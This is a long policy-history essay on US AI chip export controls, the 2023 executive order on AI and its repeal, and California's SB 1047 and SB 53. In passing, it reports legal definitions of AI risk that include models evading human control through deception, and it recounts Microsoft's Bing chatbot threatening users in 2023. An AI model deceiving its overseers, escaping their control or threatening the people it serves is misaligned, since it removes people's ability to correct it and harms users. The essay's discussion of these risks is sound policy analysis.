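The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. These were still useful for training AI and legal to sell to China. Fortune (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek bought large numbers of them before they came under the controls. Sullivan now says that the limit on connection speed "didn't make sense".

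In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with one based on processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Buchanan wishes his group had used this measure from the start. BIS also extended the rules to more than 40 other countries, because Chinese companies could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries and partners. Officials disagreed about how strict the rules should be. The Commerce Department proposed allowing a chip roughly as good as the A800, according to The Wire China, but the other departments and the White House refused.

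The first version also did not cover the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. Even a powerful processor sits idle while it waits for data, so CSIS thinks controlling memory could be more effective than controlling processors. BIS restricted this memory in December 2024, along with more chipmaking equipment and 140 more companies.

Supporters of stricter controls blame the delays on consultation with allies. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* includes the complaint that these talks left a year between updates, while China quickly found the loopholes and stockpiled what it would need. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule to block Dutch and Japanese equipment too, without waiting for the allies' consent. Buchanan calls this the more aggressive option and generally wishes the government had done more, sooner. Sullivan accepts that China obtained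 more machines because Washington negotiated, but he thinks coercing allies does long-term harm, though he admits he can't prove it. He also wanted to avoid a harsh Chinese response. China did restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but he considers those restrictions manageable.

### Whether the controls worked

Critics point to DeepSeek, whose AI models seemed to show that China could keep up despite the controls, and to Huawei, which in 2023 released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

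Sullivan replies that DeepSeek's chief executive would name a shortage of computing power as his biggest obstacle, and that the United States and its allies have far more of it than China. He also argues that China wants the controls removed because they are effective. This argument is weaker, because a government may resent a measure that costs it money even if the measure fails at its purpose. Sullivan grants that the long-term effect on the AI race is still unknown. DeepSeek's success does not settle whether the controls work, because the company trained with American chips that the first rule allowed.

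Enforcement was the controls' most obvious weakness. Buchanan thinks the best argument against them was that the government could not enforce them because BIS was chronically short of money. He answers that the government could and should have built up that capacity. This is reasonable advice, but it does not show that the government would have followed it. CSIS describes investigations that found smuggling orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers.

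In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes the two statements together.

### Loosened, then tightened again

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips across much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, but it reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell such chips to China in return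 for 15% of the revenue.

Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for such sales case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Sullivan says the change surprised him. He had expected Trump to keep the controls, partly because Trump's first administration had started them.

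Buchanan's remark that the policy had stuck was therefore too optimistic. He was right that it had support from both parties in Congress. But the executive branch had adopted the controls without a congressional vote, and it could loosen them the same way. Because few people or institutions could block a change, a small group could change policy in 2022, and Huang could later make his case directly to the president.

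Many of the people who understood the controls had also left, which a former official compared to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The Trump administration closed the White House directorate that had helped to design the controls, and BIS lost at least 30% of its export control policy and licensing staff.

The US tightened the controls again in November 2026, during a scandal over chip smuggling and Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the controls legally by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals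 most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials had long been expected to close this gap, so the scandal may have created a policy window for an existing idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen that happen before.

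At the start of December 2026, the 2022 licensing system was still in place, but it had become looser on direct sales of chips such as the H200 and stricter on remote access. Nvidia had promised to require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

### Competition abroad and restraint at home

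The controls are among the clearest cases of a forecast about AI changing government policy. But they restrained a foreign competitor, which the government already wanted to do. American chip companies lost sales, while American AI developers gained an advantage over their Chinese competitors without having to slow down or test anything.

A rule that restrained American AI developers would have the opposite effect. It would burden companies that the government wants to win, and their lobbyists could quote Sullivan's own phrase against it, since any delay at home shrinks the lead. Supporters of such a rule can reply that a country with a large lead has room to be careful. Buchanan makes a related point when discussing how to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He says that the controls only bought time, and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes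 that time. The journalist Ezra Klein pressed him in another interview on the separate problem of preparing for powerful AI at home.

Export controls can also be turned on American developers, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 when it used them against Anthropic's models.

Advocates of domestic rules could still copy the group's methods. The group had a detailed proposal before anyone asked for one, used existing legal powers, and gave sceptics reasons that did not depend on its boldest prediction. But Buchanan doubts there are many similar opportunities. Jason Matheny, who led the Georgetown think tank before joining the White House, once asked how many other policies like this had yet to be found. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government did something similar with biology equipment, but that he knew of nothing else on the scale of the chip controls.

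## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls and eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required US companies to report the safety tests of their most powerful AI models to the government. Warnings about AI had rarely become policy so fast. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

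### The spring of 2023

Officials could try ChatGPT for themselves. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed it to Biden about six months before the order, according to the short profile *Arati Prabhakar*. They asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a first grader and turn it into a song. A member of the government's AI advisory committee, quoted by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, described a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. People who had advised the White House said it had previously paid too little attention to AI. Senior officials were now meeting about AI two or three times a week.

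Two public letters added to the pressure. In one, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies refused. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed the letter. No leading company paused its training, and no government required a pause.

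In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, which was easy because it did not require them to do anything. The statement was effective at winning agreement, and campaigners later used it to brief British parliamentarians, but officials who agreed with it still had to work out what to do.

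### Warnings in the Senate

On 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording of a computer-generated imitation of his voice, reading a speech written by an AI program. New York magazine's *Congress Isn’t Ready for the AI Revolution* (2023) reports that he asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. In a clip from On the Media's *I, Robot*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

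The testimony at a second hearing, in July, was more specific. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the senators that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that most people would need, and still lacked, to carry out a large biological attack. He asked for a rule requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outside experts. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the computer scientist warned of risks up to human extinction and proposed basic safety requirements, with any system that broke them removed from the market. Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. His Republican colleague Josh Hawley asked whether Congress would "actually do anything".

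Fortune (2023) described a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on long-term AI risk. The foundation was paying for fellows in the offices of Senator Blumenthal and the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. The fellows worked on AI or a closely related issue, and critics feared they would draw Congress away from rules on harms that AI was already causing.

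### A box of test tubes

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, privately briefed White House officials on how AI could help people misuse biology. He brought a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

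The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) evidently tells the same story from the side of Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt questioned ChatGPT, put the unassembled materials into tubes and packed them in a box. A colleague then took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

The briefing could have influenced the order only if it took place before the order was issued in October 2023, and it probably came several months earlier. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the visit in the spring of 2023. That date is consistent with a New York Times report from the end of April 2026, which placed the visit "nearly three years" earlier, and with the fact that Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had started working with AI developers only in February 2023.

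The box was a clever way to persuade officials, because they did not have to understand language models or accept a forecast to see that someone had asked a chatbot for help and ended up with real materials. The messenger was also hard to dismiss, since as a former weapons inspector he knew from experience what a weapons programme looks like.

But the tubes were weaker evidence than they seemed. Someone would still have had to assemble the contents, which takes years of laboratory experience. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist quoted by The New York Times, compares it to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. The box also did not show whether a search engine or a library would have worked as well as the chatbot. A prop can make a claim memorable even when the claim is false. Colin Powell held up a vial at the UN Security Council in 2003 while he described Iraq's anthrax, but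 Iraq turned out to have no such stockpile.

Casagrande (2023) acknowledged these gaps in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, which he sent to a Senate forum that December. He said that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to measure how much chatbots would help an attacker. In a small experiment by the RAND Corporation and his own firm, teams planned an imaginary attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot did better on the operational side than those with only the internet, but no better on the science.

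His best evidence was the improvement from older to newer versions. His team put more than a dozen questions to current and simulated older versions of a model, 10,000 times in all, and the older versions did significantly worse. He wrote that a year earlier he would probably have concluded that the risk was low. This trend is a good reason to expect more capable models, but it is a forecast, and it was not what the officials saw when they looked into the box.

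### Did the briefing shape the order?

The evidence that the box influenced the order is its timing and how much of the order concerned biology, which surprised some specialists. But there are other explanations. Amodei told the July hearing that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials on its own findings, and that all of them found the results disquieting. His evidence and Casagrande's probably overlapped, since Anthropic had hired Gryphon to test its models. Officials may therefore have heard the same results from two sources, and even they would find it hard to know which one had influenced them.

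The influence of fake images and voices is better documented, because an official who was present described what Biden saw and heard, and the order contains a provision on labelling AI-generated content. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. "He was as impressed and alarmed as anyone," Reed said. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, report that such fakes led Biden to give priority to labelling.

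Reed did not rank biological risks above others. "We're just as worried about what scammers can do," he said in a Politico profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. During a cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it could not. Casagrande probably strengthened the position of officials who already cared about biosecurity, but the order would probably have covered the subject without him.

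### Why Biden did not wait for Congress

In 2022 Congress came close to passing a general privacy law, but the bill died because Republicans wanted it to override state laws and California's Democrats refused to give up their state's. Tim Wu, who worked on competition policy in the White House, called Congress "the world's greatest football-snatcher-awayer". According to the Politico profile, the failure helped convince people that technology policy would have to come from the White House.

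Biden also wanted to move quickly because he thought the government had acted too late on social media. He told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that it could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI. In May 2023 his officials gave four leading companies a month to propose rules for themselves. By July officials had secured voluntary commitments, including a promise to let outsiders test models before release. Critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that they could not have got more in a month.

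An executive order was the next step up. No senator could block it, but it still had to get through the departments. Reed chaired a meeting on AI three times a week, where security officials worried about China and Russia while economic officials worried about stifling American companies.

Issuing an executive order rather than waiting for a statute was defensible, even though a later president could undo it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a statute had a one in ten chance of passing and would have lasted ten years. Its expected life would have been one year. The order lasted longer than that, and the administration said it wanted legislation too. The danger was that an order would make the problem look solved and so reduce the pressure on Congress, which passed no general law on AI safety before Biden left office.

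### What developers had to do

The order's main requirement applied to any "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safety researchers call the last of these loss of control, and it entered an official American definition within a year of ChatGPT's release.

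Since nobody had a reliable test for these abilities, the order used computing power as a provisional measure. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a thousandth of that (10²³) if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

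Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He needed such a law because executive orders mainly instruct government agencies, and a president can impose duties on private companies only with powers Congress has granted.

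The order did not require developers to get a licence or pass a test. A company that found its model dangerously good at hacking had to report this but could still release the model. Amodei and Russell had both asked for much more in July.

### The provisions on biology

CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Buchanan had worked, reviewed the order's provisions on biological risk. Besides setting the lower reporting threshold, the order directed the Department of Homeland Security to advise the president on which AI models posed the greatest chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It had the Pentagon commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and it required a security review of the government's own data.

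The executive order's most consequential provision concerned the sale of custom DNA. Researchers can buy it by post, and most suppliers check purchases for dangerous sequences, but these checks were voluntary. The order directed the White House science office to write a screening standard and required anyone spending federal research money to buy from suppliers who followed it. CSET points out that this would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker without a federal grant. Covering that person would require a law that applied to every supplier.

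Experts had been recommending mandatory screening for almost two decades. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was in the policy stream long before anyone worried about language models, and AI opened the policy window for it. The box of test tubes may have helped persuade officials that they had a problem, but it did not supply the solution.

### Rights and present harms

The order also drew on a different tradition, one concerned with harms that were already happening, such as algorithms that unfairly decide who gets credit. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office in 2022, had worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document about these harms published eight weeks before ChatGPT. Biden's order cited the blueprint and devoted one of its eight principles to equity and civil rights.

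Nelson told Politico that while working on the blueprint for months, she learned that success in Biden's White House meant talking plainly about complicated things. Buchanan, who worked on chips and national security, gives a similar reason for his own rise. The lesson is more credible because two former officials with such different concerns have little reason to invent it. Nelson also described Reed as particularly committed to keeping algorithms from making discrimination worse.

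The blueprint was written in plain language, but it still involved compromises. White House approval took months, and the final text suggested that some principles, such as transparency, might apply differently to the police. This alarmed advocates who considered facial recognition one of the worst problems.

In 2023, people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about catastrophe often treated each other as rivals for attention. Reed refused to choose between the two concerns, saying, "My job is to lose sleep over both." Alexandra Reeve Givens, whose Center for Democracy & Technology had lobbied to keep algorithmic bias on the agenda, was "thrilled" that the order covered it. For instance, the order had the housing secretary look into AI screening of tenants. The order's breadth won it allies but also gave opponents more to dislike.

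Rob Atkinson, an old colleague of Reed's who runs a think tank friendly to the industry, disliked the whole approach. He thought the country was in a "tech panic cycle" and that the White House should have been calming people down.

### One of 78

The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump's win in November ensured its repeal. A president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing another one, as Biden had done to several of Trump's in January 2021. Repealing a statute is harder because both chambers of Congress must agree, and the president must either sign the repeal or have his veto overridden.

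Trump rescinded the AI order along with other Biden orders and memoranda, 78 in all by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he accused the previous administration of "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and of corrupting institutions with diversity programmes. These general reasons do not show whether he objected to reports on biological weapons.

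A replacement order on 23 January, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, called for AI systems free of "ideological bias". A later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), linked leadership in AI to American "dominance across many domains".

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest explanation on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned excessive regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules in particular. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

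Vance's most interesting argument was that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a fair question to put to Altman and Amodei, who had both asked the Senate for regulation. The lawyers and paperwork required by a licensing system could well keep small competitors out.

The argument is weaker against the order that Trump had just revoked. For general-purpose models, the order required reports only above a level of computing power that only the richest companies could afford, so the duty fell mainly on incumbents. The threshold for biological models was much lower and could reach smaller companies, but they too had to file reports rather than get a licence. Critics objected more convincingly that the order collected test results from software companies under the Defense Production Act,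 which Congress had passed to secure military supplies during the Korean War. But that is an argument for a proper statute, which the new administration did not propose.

### Klein's complaint

In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein put a different criticism to Buchanan, who had just left the White House and believed that extraordinarily capable AI might arrive within a few years. Klein said that such conversations begin with perhaps the most transformative technology in history, then "get a little hazy" when someone asks what to do. The Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back. AI companies had made voluntary promises, and the government had asked them for safety data. Klein wondered whether the administration and its accelerationist critics disagreed about anything except tone.

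Buchanan replied by calling for "intellectual humility". He said people can see from the trend that something is coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Chip controls were unusual, he said, because they made sense in any case. Otherwise, his colleagues had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, so that the next team would be ready to decide.

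His reply is consistent, and early rules on a poorly understood technology can do real damage. But uncertainty is a better reason to delay enacting a rule than to delay drafting one. If powerful AI was two or three years away, a government that waited for clear evidence before drafting rules would probably finish too late. Buchanan knew this from the chip controls, which succeeded partly because his group had its proposal ready.

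Klein's complaint was also a little unfair to the people who had given the warnings. By the autumn of 2023, advocates had given the Senate detailed proposals for pre-release tests, recalls and a new agency, and Blumenthal's subcommittee had plans for a licensing system. The administration had not said which of these measures it would adopt, or what evidence would persuade it to do so.

### What outlasted the change of government

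The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and gave it work to do. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, included a provision on testing models for biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* commended this provision. The argument about biological weapons was back in official policy six months after the repeal, while the administration had rejected the language of equity outright. Officials who rejected Biden's order could still accept a security argument for part of it.

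Most of the people who might have acted on that case had left. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. Former officials cited in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, say that the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The work fell to a changing handful of others, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and an Air Force doctor. The administration also closed a health security unit in the National Security Council and removed all the staff of the pandemic office. It revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

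Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and some lost influence in the changes they describe. However, three of the four worked for Trump as well as Biden, and the fate of the DNA screening policy supports their account. The White House science office had issued its standard in 2024. Trump did not abolish it when he revoked the order. He told officials to produce a better version by August 2025, but a year after that deadline they had not done so. A White House official told the Post that the old policy was inadequate and that work on a stronger one continued. That may be true, and the first version did have gaps. But the delay looks like what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, where new letters lapsed after a successful trial because nobody had the job of sending them.

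Funding is a less clear measure. The New York Times reports that budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in a year, but the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank quoted in the Post's report, found that actual spending peaked in 2024 and had so far declined only slightly.

In June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed officials with its hacking ability, a new executive order brought back government testing before release, on a voluntary basis. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in the one Trump had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged Trump to restore the White House's own capacity.

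In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action, agreed before a crisis. Biden's 2023 order also lacked such triggers. Officials would have learned that a model had failed a test, but the order did not commit them to act.

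## California's vetoed and signed AI safety bills

Biden's executive order let a company release a model that had failed its safety tests, as long as the company reported the results. In August 2024, while the order was still in force, California's legislature tried to go further by passing SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

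### What the bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a very large model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned release if that risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

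Throughout, developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Under that standard, a court decides, often after something has gone wrong, whether the precautions were good enough. The court could consider whether a company's safety protocol was worse than its competitors'.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It doesn't have to meet anyone else's safety standard, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

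| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus costly modified versions | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models, and operators of large computing clusters | All developers of such models, but the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue |
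| Harms in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from AI acting with little oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | No audit, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
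| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Prominent supporters | The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Anthropic and the leaders of Newsom's expert group |
| Prominent opponents | Google, Meta's chief AI scientist, the researcher Fei-Fei Li, several members of Congress | California Chamber of Commerce |
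| Main argument | Prevent a catastrophe before it happens | Let the public see how companies manage risk, without slowing innovation |

The bills differed most in their penalties. SB 1047 allowed up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one, on top of any damages. For a model with $200 million of training compute, those limits were $20 million and $60 million. They applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

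In other respects the bills were more similar than the reaction to them suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* points out that most of SB 1047's safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 requires the same of large developers. Wiener mainly gave up the outside standard of care, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

### The governor's reasons

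In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large system would face strict rules even for "the most basic functions". He wanted the law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

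SB 53 did not resolve the objection about size, because it still selects models by computing power, and a small but dangerous model would fall outside it just as easily. The legislature conceded in the text that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. SB 53 also applies regardless of how customers use a model. If Newsom had considered these flaws decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

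Newsom could reply that a crude threshold does less damage in a milder law. If it catches a harmless model, SB 53 requires some paperwork from the developer, whereas SB 1047 would have added audits and the threat of a lawsuit. His own experts later described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". This defence is reasonable, but it implies that his real objection was to the bill's strictness, which the veto message mentions only in passing.

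Newsom's call for evidence is harder to judge. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms in time to amend the bill.

Newsom asked three academics to report on how California should approach the most capable models. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that policymakers don't need to wait for observed harm, just as people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The group therefore accepted forecasts, simulations and historical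 comparisons as evidence. This conclusion is more persuasive because Li, one of the group's leaders, had opposed the earlier bill.

The evidence had also grown by June 2025, when the group published its final report. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Google had reported that a Gemini model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The governor had better grounds for acting than in 2024, although much of this evidence came from the companies he was about to regulate.

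Yet SB 1047 would itself have produced evidence. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and auditors to report every year. If a lack of evidence was the main problem, Newsom could have asked for a bill that kept those requirements and dropped the ban on release. Instead he vetoed the bill and appointed a group to study the subject.

### Other explanations for the veto

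Industry opposition probably mattered. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes heavy opposition from across the technology sector, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reports it. Google thanked Newsom after the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He had hinted at a veto earlier that month at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. In his veto message he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind, since a governor may sincerely want to protect his state's most successful industry.

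The bills' different treatment of liability fits the same explanation. Newsom wrote in 2024 that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors", then signed SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million. The industry was also less united by then, because Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires its competitors to publish one too.

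Federal politicians had also opposed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of AI causing mass casualties. The wording resembles Newsom's, but the argument was common at the time and he could have heard it elsewhere.

Federal policy had changed more clearly. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and Biden's order was in force. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for others in the absence of national standards. This is at least consistent with his veto message, which had accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

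### What the comparison can show

The bill's content and main argument, the state of the technology, federal policy and Wiener's relationship with the governor's office all changed within a year. Two cases are too few to show how much each change contributed to the different outcome.

Comparing the two bills can rule out some simpler explanations, because a feature they shared cannot by itself have caused the veto. Both came from Wiener, selected models by computing power, and rested on warnings about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting without human control. SB 53 explicitly covers a model "evading the control" of its developer, so a governor can sign a law based on the fear of losing control of AI.

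SB 1047 also had enough support to pass the legislature, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom stopped it with a veto. Overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, and the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required.

Wiener's best move was probably to take the governor's stated condition literally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the Assembly amended SB 53 after the experts reported, adding duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The bill's opening findings cite the report and copy one of its principles word for word. Newsom had called for that report himself, so rejecting a bill built on it would have been awkward. His office also took part in the drafting this time. In its press release, *Governor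 Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The three leaders of the expert group also say there that the law moves California towards their principle of "trust but verify".

The sponsors' persistence also helped. Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led group, had sponsored both bills, so they were ready to try again when the governor's experts issued their report. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the signing the conclusion of a multi-year campaign.

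### How much evidence is enough

The veto became an example in a wider dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence but argue that governments can demand so much of it that they never act. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch after nine successful missions had led engineers to neglect warnings.

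In such conditions, a government that waits for proof may not act until the harm has happened. Casper and colleagues show how old this demand for proof is by printing three statements without attribution and asking readers to guess the subject. The statements, which are hard to tell apart, come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the Lofgren letter, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

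The expert group tells the history of both industries in more detail. By the 1950s researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies spent years telling the public that the science was unsettled. S. J. Green, who had helped run a tobacco company's campaign of doubt, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the companies reached their big legal settlement with the states in 1998. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

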